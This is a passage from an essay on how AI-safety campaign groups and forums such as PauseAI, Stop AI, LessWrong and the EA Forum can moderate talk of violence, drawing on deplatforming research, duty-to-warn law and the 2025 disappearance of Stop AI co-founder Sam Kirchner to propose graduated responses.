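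Organisations with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover of no more than €10 million are exempt from most of the Act's further duties. The Act also covers only services normally provided for payment, so a charity might argue that its free forum is not covered. Discord stores the messages posted on its platform, so PauseAI's foundation is probably a customer there and not a host.

People who run a server may still be liable under European law. In *Sanchez v. France* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights upheld, by 13 votes to 4, the conviction of a local politician who had left other people's hateful comments about Muslims on his public Facebook page for about six weeks. A French court had fined him €4,000, which an appeal court reduced to €3,000. The European judges gave weight to his being a politician in an election campaign, so the ruling may not extend to a volunteer, but it is a reason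 not to assume that only the platform can be held responsible.

Discord also passes some of its burden to server owners by contract. It says that owners of public servers have "some additional responsibility", and that their moderators should deal with reports and know when to refer them to the company. Discord's *Violent Extremism Policy Explainer* tells users not to share content that glorifies or encourages violence, "even as a joke". The company can also act against accounts just for being in servers that break these rules. PauseAI is probably more likely to lose its server than to be fined.

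### Whether removing people works

Removing people who break the rules seems to improve the place they leave. In 2015 Reddit, a large collection of forums, closed one that mocked fat people and another that mocked black people. Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues compared their users with similar people elsewhere on the site, using more than 100 million posts and comments. Many users of the closed forums left Reddit. Those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%, and the forums they moved to did not become noticeably more hateful.

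People who leave a moderated platform may behave worse elsewhere. In 2021 Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied two Reddit communities, r/The_Donald and r/Incels, whose members moved to other websites after Reddit acted against them. Both communities shrank and attracted fewer newcomers, but users who moved from r/The_Donald became more hostile and showed more signs of radicalisation. The same year, Shiza Ali and colleagues found that people who joined Gab, a loosely moderated network, after Twitter or Reddit suspended them became more active and more toxic there, though their potential audience was smaller.

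A 2023 study by two Meta researchers, Daniel Robert Thomas and Laila Wahedi, examined six cases in which Facebook removed a hate group's known members. The rest of the group's audience then saw and posted less hateful material on average. The people closest to the removed members reacted angrily at first but calmed down over time.

In a 2025 paper that looked beyond a single platform, Horta Ribeiro and another team studied 165 removals of 101 influencers. Removal reduced the influencers' public reach. A year later, Google searches for them were about 63% lower than they would otherwise have been, and visits to their Wikipedia pages were about 43% lower.

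These studies measured words or attention, not violence. They also covered influencers and whole communities, whereas a campaign server's moderators usually have to decide about one person with few followers. A ban is likely to help if the danger is that he will recruit others. If he might attack someone himself, the findings on people who moved elsewhere are a reason for caution, because a ban may leave him angrier and out of the moderators' sight.

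Researchers have also found effects, mostly small, from milder measures. Mustafa Mikdat Yildirim and colleagues warned Twitter users who followed a recently suspended account that they could be suspended too. The warning reduced their hateful language by roughly a tenth for about a week. In 2021 Dominik Hangartner and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,350 Twitter users who had posted racist messages. Users posted slightly fewer such messages over the next four weeks after receiving replies that asked them to consider the feelings of the people they were insulting. Jokes and warnings about consequences had no consistent effect.

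Warnings like the one PauseAI gave Moreno-Gama may briefly curb ordinary rudeness, but nobody has shown that they deter someone who is considering an attack.

### Three policies on advocating violence

LessWrong, the EA Forum and PauseAI have quite different policies on members who argue for violence.

| What a member posts | LessWrong | EA Forum | PauseAI's server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threat, or a plan to attack somebody | Moderators would very probably remove a plan and report it | Moderators may remove it and ban the member | The code of conduct forbids threats, and PauseAI may tell the authorities |
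| An argument that violence against some large group is right | Allowed | Moderators may remove it | The code does not mention it, but Discord forbids encouraging violence |
| A question about whether violence could ever be right | Allowed | Moderators have disagreed | The code does not mention it |

LessWrong's policy comes mostly from its moderators' comments on particular cases. They allow people to advocate violence in general terms, and expect other readers to vote such posts down and argue against them. They would remove an invitation to join a firebombing and pass what they knew to the police. They decide cases between these two as they arise. When one user wrote alarming comments, they took away his ability to send private messages.

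The EA Forum's *Guide to norms on the Forum* discourages "materials advocating major harm or illegal activities" and anything readers may easily perceive as doing so. It lists threats of violence separately. Moderators may delete such material or ban its author.

PauseAI's general code does not mention advocacy of violence. The promise of nonviolence is in its code for protesters, so people who only use the server have not made it. The moderators evidently expect more than the general code states, since they warned Moreno-Gama over a message that contained no explicit call to violence. Adding a sentence to the general code that forbids members to encourage or praise violence would make that expectation explicit.

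The EA Forum's rule has been difficult to apply. Moderators banned a user for a month after he ended a post by asking whether murdering a meat-eater should be considered "ethical". Two established users appealed, and three people who had taken no part in the decision reviewed it. According to the EA Forum, all three thought a rule of this kind made sense, but one thought the post was acceptable because it was not a call to action. The other two thought it broke the rule but disagreed about whether it deserved a temporary ban or only a warning.

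The moderators replaced the ban with a warning and a three-week limit of one comment every three days and one post a week. They did so partly because the user's score from readers' votes was −38, he had repeatedly submitted similar posts, and he appeared to have lied about using a second account. They also apologised for a rushed ban notice that had left out these reasons.

In another case, the EA Forum banned a user for a month for "promoting violence". A reader objected that the user had only expressed an emotional wish for people to suffer if they did something hypothetical. Whether or not the ban was right, a notice that exaggerates an offence can damage someone's reputation and makes the rule harder to understand. A short, neutral description would have avoided most of the problem without republishing the post.

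### Debating whether violence could be justified

Almost everyone accepts that violence is sometimes right, for example in self-defence or against a tyrant. A forum that discusses ethics can hardly avoid the subject, and someone who believes that AI may kill everyone will sooner or later ask whether violence could be right to prevent that. Moderators need to decide whether to allow the question on the forum.

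One argument for allowing debate about violence is that a ban can make violence look more popular than it is. If readers never see anyone defend an attack, they cannot tell whether members reject it or are not allowed to mention it. jimrandomh, a LessWrong developer, has given this as a reason against visible censorship. The developer is not worried that anyone will win an argument for violence on the site, and also sees deleting a post that argues for it as a step towards hiding incriminating information. If the post stays up, the people it threatens can see it and take precautions.

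An open debate is only weak evidence of what members privately think. Supporting violence in public is dangerous and embarrassing, so sympathisers will often keep quiet even where the rules let them speak. One reason for letting them speak is to change their minds, but LessWrong automatically limits how often people with many downvotes can post, which makes a long attempt at persuasion less likely. An open debate may still persuade a reader who never posts.

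The more serious objection is that people who are already willing to attack somebody may find one another on the forum. One of them can post an argument for violence, and even if other members reject it, another can send a private message. A well-known forum about the dangers of AI is an obvious place to look for a partner.

A second objection is about who reads the forum. In the dispute over the meat-eater post, one commenter noted that some people first meet effective altruism there, and that such questions are easier to discuss in person. Another wanted to forbid hypotheticals about murdering real, recognisable people, arguing that a philosopher can usually make the same point with an example of a person left to drown in a pond. Someone then asked whether that rule would also forbid discussing the death penalty. A defender of open debate warned that if a forum avoids any topic its worst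 readers might misuse, its fiercest enemies and craziest readers will always decide what it can discuss.

That warning applies to some extent to a forum meant for working out what is true, but much less to a campaign server. PauseAI's members have already agreed to seek a treaty by lawful means, and newcomers join its server to find out what to do next. A thread there on whether to attack a data centre is close to a discussion of the group's own tactics. A forum for philosophical argument may allow the question if it has enough moderators, but moderators of a campaign server should normally refuse it and explain why. Stop AI's "yes" would have been better with two more sentences giving the group's reasons for rejecting violence.

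A forum that does host the debate should set terms:

- *No identifiable targets.* Members may discuss whether sabotage can ever be right, but not whether to sabotage a particular company or hurt a particular person.
- *No practical detail.* Dates, methods, addresses and security arrangements do not help anybody decide whether violence is right.
- *No recruiting.* Moderators should remove contact details from these threads, and should be ready to block private messages from a member who seems to be looking for partners.
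- *Somebody answers.* If nobody has replied to an argument for violence within a day, a moderator should write a reply or hide the post until someone does.
- *No surprise about the police.* The rules should state that moderators will report plans to hurt people.

Telling members that moderators may report them will make someone with a dangerous plan more guarded and harder to talk out of it. But a forum that invited people to confess dangerous thoughts and then secretly passed the confessions to the police would deceive all of them, including the great majority who were only arguing, and would lose their trust the first time anyone found out.

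These terms would not have covered every message in the April case. One message, "It's time to actually act," contains no target or argument, so how moderators handle ambiguous posts matters more than how they run debates.

### Duties in proportion to size

Learned Hand's test, which weighs the burden of a precaution against the risk it removes, is a sensible guide here because the burden depends so much on a server's size. If a moderator needs twenty seconds per message, reading the hundred messages posted on PauseAI's server each day takes about 33 minutes, which a few volunteers can manage. At 5,000 messages a day, reading them all would take nearly 28 hours, so moderators have to rely on members' reports.

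| Duty | One administrator, a few dozen members | Volunteer team, thousands of members | Forum with paid staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear rules | A few sentences that everyone sees on joining | A written code that covers threats and advocacy of violence | The same, with explained decisions and an appeal |
| Reporting channel | The administrator's contact details | An address that several people check | A report button and staff who answer within a set time |
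| Second reader | A trusted friend outside the group | Another moderator | A moderator with some training in assessing threats |
| Reply to despair | A private message | A named volunteer who follows up | Staff who can refer people to professional help |
| Preserved records | Screenshots in a safe place | A restricted log of serious decisions | A written policy on what to keep and for how long |

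Of the ways to moderate a forum, posting rules has the best evidence behind it. In a randomised experiment published in 2019, J. Nathan Matias studied 2,190 discussions on r/science, a large Reddit forum. Some had a notice at the top stating the rules and that moderators enforced them. Newcomers in those discussions were about eight percentage points more likely to follow the rules, and on average 70% more of them took part. This is some reassurance for volunteers who worry that rules will put people off, although r/science is for discussing research, not organising protests.

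A reporting channel should be easy to use for someone who isn't sure that anything is wrong. The EA Forum tells users that they can report a post even if they don't know whether it broke a rule. PauseAI's safeguarding protocol gives similar advice about people who may be in danger, and requires moderators to pass such concerns to a designated person. Its list of warning signs should also include talk of harming others, since a moderator may not think of that as a safeguarding matter.

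#### A second reader

Reasonable people disagree about ambiguous posts, so a single moderator's reaction depends heavily on her sense of humour and how tired she is. A second person should read each one before hearing the first moderator's opinion. If a server has fifty such posts a year and each takes ten minutes, the second reader will spend about eight hours a year on them.

The two should also look at what else the person has written. A moderator spending twenty seconds on each message could have reread all 34 of Moreno-Gama's in about eleven minutes. That might have revealed nothing, since PauseAI says none of them called for violence, but the check takes so little time that it is worth doing even if it rarely finds anything.

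A moderator should then usually ask the member what he meant. This is the easiest way to distinguish a petitioner from someone who admires Mangione, and an innocent member can clear himself in a sentence. The member may lie or stop posting, and the moderators should record that too. They shouldn't interrogate him or investigate his life. If his answer suggests that somebody is in danger, moderation is no longer enough.

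#### A human reply to despair

Some members will write that everyone is going to die and nothing they do can matter. Most of them are frightened and have no thought of hurting anyone. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* acknowledges that some people have lost faith in democracy and feel desperate, and offers them a "vision of hope". The essay is a good public statement, but a member who posts something desperate late at night needs someone to reply.

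The reply to a frightened member should come from a named person, respond to what he wrote and invite him to keep talking. It should not promise that everything will be fine, since he has probably read too much to believe it. If the member wants to help, the volunteer can suggest something specific, such as a local meeting on Thursday. PauseAI's protesters promise to put "action over doom", which suits a march. On a chat server, moderators should avoid applying that principle so strictly that frightened members learn to hide how they feel.

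Volunteer moderators should not try to treat someone who may be psychotic, but they can give him the number of a crisis line, encourage him to talk to his family or doctor, and call emergency services if he seems to be in immediate danger. The EA Forum lists contact people for users who have received a threat or think that another user is in a mental health crisis. A smaller group could choose two members to answer such messages, so that moderators don't each assume that another has replied.

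#### Preserved records

After the attack, a PauseAI moderator began deleting a banned user's posts. This is a sensible way to deal with spam, but after a serious incident it can destroy evidence that the police need or that would clear the group. A better procedure is to save a copy of the posts and then hide them from the public.

A group should also record smaller decisions when it makes them. For an ambiguous post, it is enough to save the message, the surrounding conversation, the date, and what the moderators decided and why. The conversation matters because a sentence that sounds sinister alone may have been a reply to a joke. Without this record, the moderators will later have to reconstruct their reasoning when everyone knows what happened, and hindsight will affect them as much as their critics.

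Such a log holds sensitive information about people who have mostly done nothing wrong, so few moderators should have access to it, and the group should delete entries after a fixed period unless a case is still open. PauseAI's protocol tells chapter leaders to delete their own notes after sending them to a secure address. This protects members' privacy, but somebody should first check that the secure copy arrived. If a member is later accused of violence, the group should immediately stop all routine deletion, including automatic deletion.

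## Expulsion and warning

Sometimes a group has to do more than moderate a member's posts. In November 2025, members of Stop AI had to decide whether to expel Sam Kirchner, one of the group's founders, and whom to warn about him.

### Six days in November

KQED reported that Kirchner (27), Wynd Kaufmyn and Guido Reichstadter were already awaiting trial for trespassing and other charges connected with their protests outside OpenAI's offices. No published report mentions a charge of violence against any AI company.

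On Sunday 16 November, members met to plan a demonstration. Kirchner disagreed with the others about the wording of its message and left, saying he would go ahead on his own. Matthew Hall, whom members had elected leader less than three weeks earlier, says Kirchner demanded access to the group's money that evening. Hall says that he refused because he was worried about what Kirchner might spend it on, and that Kirchner then punched him several times in the head. Kaufmyn went with Hall to the hospital, where staff examined him for concussion. Nobody has published Kirchner's account.

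By Monday, Hall says, Kirchner was apologetic but frustrated by the movement's slow progress, and told him, "The nonviolence ship has sailed for me." Members called the San Francisco police to say they were worried about what Kirchner might do, but nothing came of the call. They decided he could not stay in Stop AI and handled the matter privately for the next few days. Hall feared Kirchner might get a weapon and use it against AI companies' employees. But members were in touch with him until Thursday evening, and at that point did not think he had a weapon or was an immediate threat.

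Shortly before 4 a.m. on Friday 21 November, Kirchner posted that he was no longer part of Stop AI. Techdirt reports that he then missed a court hearing and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. Members went to his home in West Oakland and found the door unlocked, his laptop and phone inside, and his bicycle gone. They called the police again and alerted security staff at the main AI companies.

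Just before 11 a.m., the police received a call about a man threatening to hurt people near OpenAI's offices. OpenAI told employees to stay inside, showed them photographs of Kirchner and advised them to take off their badges when they left. A senior member of its security team later told them there was no sign of "active threat activity". Stop AI named Kirchner publicly the next day.

Accounts of what he threatened conflict. Callers told the police that he had threatened to "murder people" at several OpenAI offices, and a police radio message suggested that he might have bought weapons. But Stop AI wrote on 22 November that it knew of no specific threat. The callers may have known something the group's leaders did not, or a fear that he might get a weapon may have become more definite as people passed it on. By December the police were warning that he could be armed and dangerous.

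Kirchner was still missing in April 2026, according to Goldman. Gazetteer SF reports that before her trial, Kaufmyn looked into a livestream camera and asked him to get in touch. In July, Kahan (2026) still described the disappearance as a mystery in a Hebrew article for the Israeli news site ynet.

City Journal argued that Stop AI's ideas could give a would-be assassin a moral justification, but praised the group for publicising the disappearance and alerting the police. Stop AI was also careful not to claim more than it knew in its statement, which ended with a message to Kirchner that the group cared about him and that, as far as it knew, he had not "yet crossed a line you can't come back from". This was a sensible thing to tell a frightened man who might be reading, because someone who thinks his life is already ruined has less reason to hold back, though some readers thought it played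 down the danger. The slogans that followed ("We WILL win") were out of place on a weekend when OpenAI's staff were afraid of being shot.

### The duty to warn after Tarasoff

People who say a group had a "duty to warn" are usually borrowing the phrase from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision.

Prosenjit Poddar, a graduate student at Berkeley, had become obsessed with Tatiana Tarasoff, a young woman who did not return his interest. In the summer of 1969 he told Lawrence Moore, a psychologist at the university's hospital, that he meant to kill her. He didn't name her, but Moore could easily have worked out who she was. Moore asked the campus police to detain Poddar. Officers questioned him, thought he was rational and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior then told the staff to take no further action.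 Tarasoff was in Brazil at the time, and nobody warned her or her parents. Poddar killed her in October, after she came home.

Her parents sued the university, the therapists and the police. The court held that a therapist who concludes, or by the standards of the profession should have concluded, that a patient is a serious danger to someone else must "use reasonable care to protect the intended victim". That may mean warning the victim, calling the police or having the patient committed to hospital. The parties settled before trial, so no jury decided whether the therapists had been careless.

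The duty rests on the therapist's relationship with the patient. A therapist takes responsibility for someone's treatment, has training in judging danger and has some power to intervene. The court found that the campus police had no such relationship with Poddar or Tarasoff, and so had no duty to warn her, although they had questioned him about the threat. A fellow campaigner who hears a similar threat is therefore very unlikely to owe the target any legal duty.

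Justice Clark, dissenting, thought the duty would make people less safe because patients would stop confiding in therapists, and therapists would warn about many harmless people, since violence is hard to predict. California later narrowed the duty by statute. A therapist can now be liable only if the patient has made a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim, and can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police.

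In 2018 the same court held that universities must take reasonable care to protect students from foreseeable violence in class, in a case where one student had stabbed another in a UCLA chemistry laboratory. But a university chooses its students and controls the classroom, whereas a campaign group controls very little of its members' lives. A group is more likely to take on a duty by making a promise. If an organiser promises to call a worried employee if an expelled member turns up, and the employee relies on this, a court might well find that the organiser had a duty to call.

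### Reporting a planned crime

American law generally allows bystanders to keep quiet about a planned crime. The federal offence of misprision applies only to someone who knows that another person has committed a federal felony, doesn't report it and takes active steps to conceal it. However, conspiracy is itself a crime, so a moderator who deletes plotters' messages to protect them could be guilty of misprision even if the attack never happens. A few states go further, such as Ohio, which makes it a crime to knowingly fail to report a felony that has taken place or is under way.

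Members in Europe may have stricter duties. In Britain, under section 38B of the *Terrorism Act 2000*, anyone who fails without reasonable excuse to disclose information that they believe might help prevent an act of terrorism can go to prison for up to ten years. Article 136 of the Dutch criminal code requires people who know that somebody intends to commit certain serious crimes, including murder and arson that endangers life, to tell the authorities or the person under threat while there is still time to prevent the crime. If they deliberately stay silent and the crime happens, they can go to prison for up to a year. A Dutch volunteer for PauseAI may therefore have a legal duty that an American volunteer in the same conversation does not.

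Under California law, people usually can't be sued for what they tell the police unless they knew it was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. Public posts have much less protection, so reporting to the police first is legally safer, as well as fairer.

### Who hears about a plan

People close to an attacker often know something beforehand. In 2014 Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert published a study of 119 terrorists in the United States and Europe who had acted alone or in pairs. In 82% of cases other people knew about the grievance behind the attack, and in 64% the attacker had told friends or relatives that he intended to do something like it.

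The FBI's 2019 study of lone offenders covered 52 people who carried out terrorist attacks in the United States between 1972 and 2015. Of these, 96% had produced writings or videos for others to see, but people can publish their opinions without revealing a plan. In 2021, Jillian Peterson and colleagues examined 170 people who had committed mass public shootings in the United States since 1966 and found that just under half had told someone they meant to do harm. Those who had been suicidal or had received counselling were more likely to have told someone, and the researchers suggested that doing so was often a cry for help.

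The intended victim is much less likely to hear of a planned attack. In a 1990s study for the US Secret Service, Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil examined 83 people who had attacked prominent Americans or come close to doing so. Fewer than one in ten had sent a direct threat to the target or the police. An AI executive's security team can therefore read every angry email and still miss a man whose friends are worried about him.

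Friends often do not pass on what they hear. In a 2018 FBI study of 63 gunmen, in 54% of cases someone who had noticed worrying behaviour did nothing about it, and in 41% someone told the police.

All these researchers studied attackers in retrospect, so they can't say how many people talk the same way and never hurt anyone. For every six attackers who told somebody beforehand, there may have been 600 harmless people who said equally alarming things, or 6,000, so the chance that someone who talks this way will attack could be about 1% or about 0.1%. Nobody knows the true number, but violent thoughts are common. When Douglas Kenrick and Virgil Sheets surveyed American undergraduates in 1993, 73% of the men and 66% of the women said they had fantasised about killing someone.

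### The case for warning somebody

Suppose Tom tells Priya, a friend from his local campaign group, that he has bought a gun and has been watching an executive's house. She can probably prevent a death with a phone call. The executive can't protect himself from a danger he doesn't know about, and Tom has no right to her silence, even if she promised it beforehand. If she says nothing and Tom kills the man, she has done something seriously wrong, though she has not committed the murder.

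Most cases are much less clear than Tom's. A mistaken warning can badly hurt an innocent person, as a case involving Anthropic suggests. The company reported a man to the police, saying he had told its chatbot, Claude, that he had bought a rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". The man told The San Francisco Standard that he hadn't been serious. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* reports that the police did not arrest him and prosecutors did not charge him. Anthropic was right to take the message seriously. But it cited its own policy and would not show the police the messages, so they had to rely on its summary. A campaigner who makes a report should pass on the exact words, say when and where she heard them, and separate them from what she fears they mean.

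Warning the police can also betray a friend's trust, and Clark's worry about therapists' patients applies to friends too. Priya can reduce this harm by telling Tom, before he confides anything, that she will keep his secrets unless somebody is in danger. If it is safe, she may also tell him that she is going to call the police.

A third objection is that American police sometimes kill mentally ill people whom worried relatives have asked them to check on. By The Washington Post's count, about a fifth of the people police have shot dead since 2015 had shown signs of mental illness. This is a strong reason to ask for a mental health crisis team when nobody is in immediate danger, and to tell the police that the person is unwell and, if true, unarmed. A caller in California can also ask the police about a gun violence restraining order, which lets a judge temporarily stop someone from having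 or buying guns without a criminal charge. Such an order would have suited the fear among Kirchner's colleagues that he would get a weapon, but there is no public sign that anyone considered one.

### Companies that watch activists

Campaigners who report a member also risk helping companies monitor lawful critics. In September 2026 Daniel Boguslaw reported in *The American Prospect*, a left-leaning magazine, that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor people who oppose rapid AI development. He described its approach as "pre-crime".

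His evidence was a job advertisement and a podcast. The advertisement, for an intelligence specialist at Anthropic, listed "activism" among the threats to track, alongside terrorism and crime. On the podcast, recorded in 2025, an Anthropic security manager said a contractor, Samdesk, had warned the company that a protest near one of its executives would start earlier than planned. The company used the hour's notice to take the executive into a hotel by a service entrance. Another manager said the aim was to become "predictive and preventative".

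Anthropic did not respond to Boguslaw's request for comment. In July, it had told The Wall Street Journal that it tracked "concerning behavior" through a "person-of-interest process" to notice early when someone was becoming more dangerous. The Journal reported that Anthropic's security staff were already tracking several of the people involved in incidents the company reported to the police.

This evidence shows that Anthropic watches protests near its staff and keeps records on people who worry it. It doesn't show that the company keeps files on peaceful campaigners, and using a side door to avoid a crowd is harmless. But listing activism among threats makes it easy for the company's analysts to treat a critic as a suspect, and the advertisement doesn't explain how they would distinguish the two. Anthropic could partly answer this question by publishing its criteria for opening and closing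 files.

Companies also have a reason to report too many people. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told the Standard that AI firms could face significant liability if they said nothing and a crime followed. He said that as the firms become more hated, they will face more pressure to disclose names, even when they know some of those people should not be targets.

A campaign group can warn a company without adding to this. It should report one person's specific conduct, say why it is worried, and refuse requests for membership lists or the names of the person's friends. If there is time, going to the police first also leaves the decision to officials who answer to courts. But if someone may be on his way to an office, the people inside need to know at once.

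### After the expulsion

Expelling a dangerous member takes him away from the people most likely to notice if he gets worse. If they then forget about him, everyone else may be less safe, because no one else knew he was a concern.

OpenAI faced a version of this problem when it banned a ChatGPT user in 2025. Some of its staff debated telling the police, but its leaders decided that the risk was not "credible and imminent" enough, according to Mother Jones (2026). Eight months later, in February 2026, the same user, aged 18, killed eight people, including five children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The local police already knew about other worrying behaviour, so a report might not have prevented the killings, but it would have given them information that the ban did not.

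A chat company can do little after a ban except report it, but a campaign group usually has somebody who knows the person. Stop AI's members met Kirchner after the alleged assault and stayed in contact until the night before he disappeared, which was much better than cutting him off. The group's weak point was its follow-up with the police. When Monday's call led to nothing, members had four days in which they could have called again, asked for an officer who deals with threats and offered Hall's account of the assault in writing, though nobody can say whether this would have changed anything.

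A group can stay in touch with a member it expelled for hitting a colleague without everyone remaining friends with him. One person whom he trusts, and who isn't afraid of him, can agree to call him every few days and tell the organisers if he stops answering. If he joins another group, the first group can privately tell the new group's organisers why it removed him, but should say only what it can support. Telling them that he punched a colleague on Sunday is useful, but calling him a terrorist could cause panic and possibly a lawsuit.

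### From a private talk to a public notice

A group needs more evidence before taking a step that would do more harm to an innocent person. Suppose an attack would do 1,000 units of harm, and each step has an even chance of preventing it if the person is dangerous. If he is harmless, a private talk does him 1 unit of harm, a report to the police 20 and naming him publicly 200. The private talk is then worthwhile if the chance that he is dangerous is above about 0.2%, the police report if it is above about 4%, and the public naming if it is above about 29%. These figures are invented, and a private talk probably works less often than a police report, but the order would stay the same under most reasonable assumptions.

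| Step | What should trigger it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Private talk | An ambiguous remark about violence, or despair | Ask what he meant, and whether he is all right |
| Outside help | He keeps returning to the subject, stops sleeping or cuts himself off | Involve a friend, relative or crisis line, and tell a second organiser |
| Loss of access | He renounces nonviolence, or wants money or addresses without a good reason | Suspend his role and change the passwords |
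| Expulsion | He assaults or threatens somebody, or will not accept the rule against violence | Tell him why, and name one person who will stay in touch |
| Police or crisis team | An assault, or talk of hurting people together with a target, a weapon or a plan | Give exact words and dates, and ask what will happen next |
| Warning to the target | Someone can identify the people at risk, and he may be able to reach them | Tell their security staff directly |
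| Public notice | Nobody can find him, and private warnings can't reach everyone at risk | Ask the police first, then publish only what people need to protect themselves |

A group should begin with the step the facts call for. If Tom says he is outside the house with a gun, Priya should call the emergency number immediately and leave the private talk to someone trained for it. Victims of an assault decide for themselves whether to press charges, and organisers should not discourage them for the sake of the group's reputation.

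By this table, Stop AI was right to expel Kirchner and call the police on the Monday, and right to alert the companies on the Friday, after he had vanished. Naming him publicly is harder to justify, because OpenAI and the police already had his name and photograph, and the group had told the other main companies privately. But the group could not be sure it had reached everyone he might approach, and somebody who saw the notice might have found him in time to help. On balance, the notice was defensible, though it has linked his name with a planned massacre that nobody has shown he intended.

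A group that publishes such a notice should therefore put one person in charge of updating it. If the subject of the notice is found safe, or the police decide that he was never a danger, the group should say so as prominently as it published the warning, and ask the companies it warned to correct their records.
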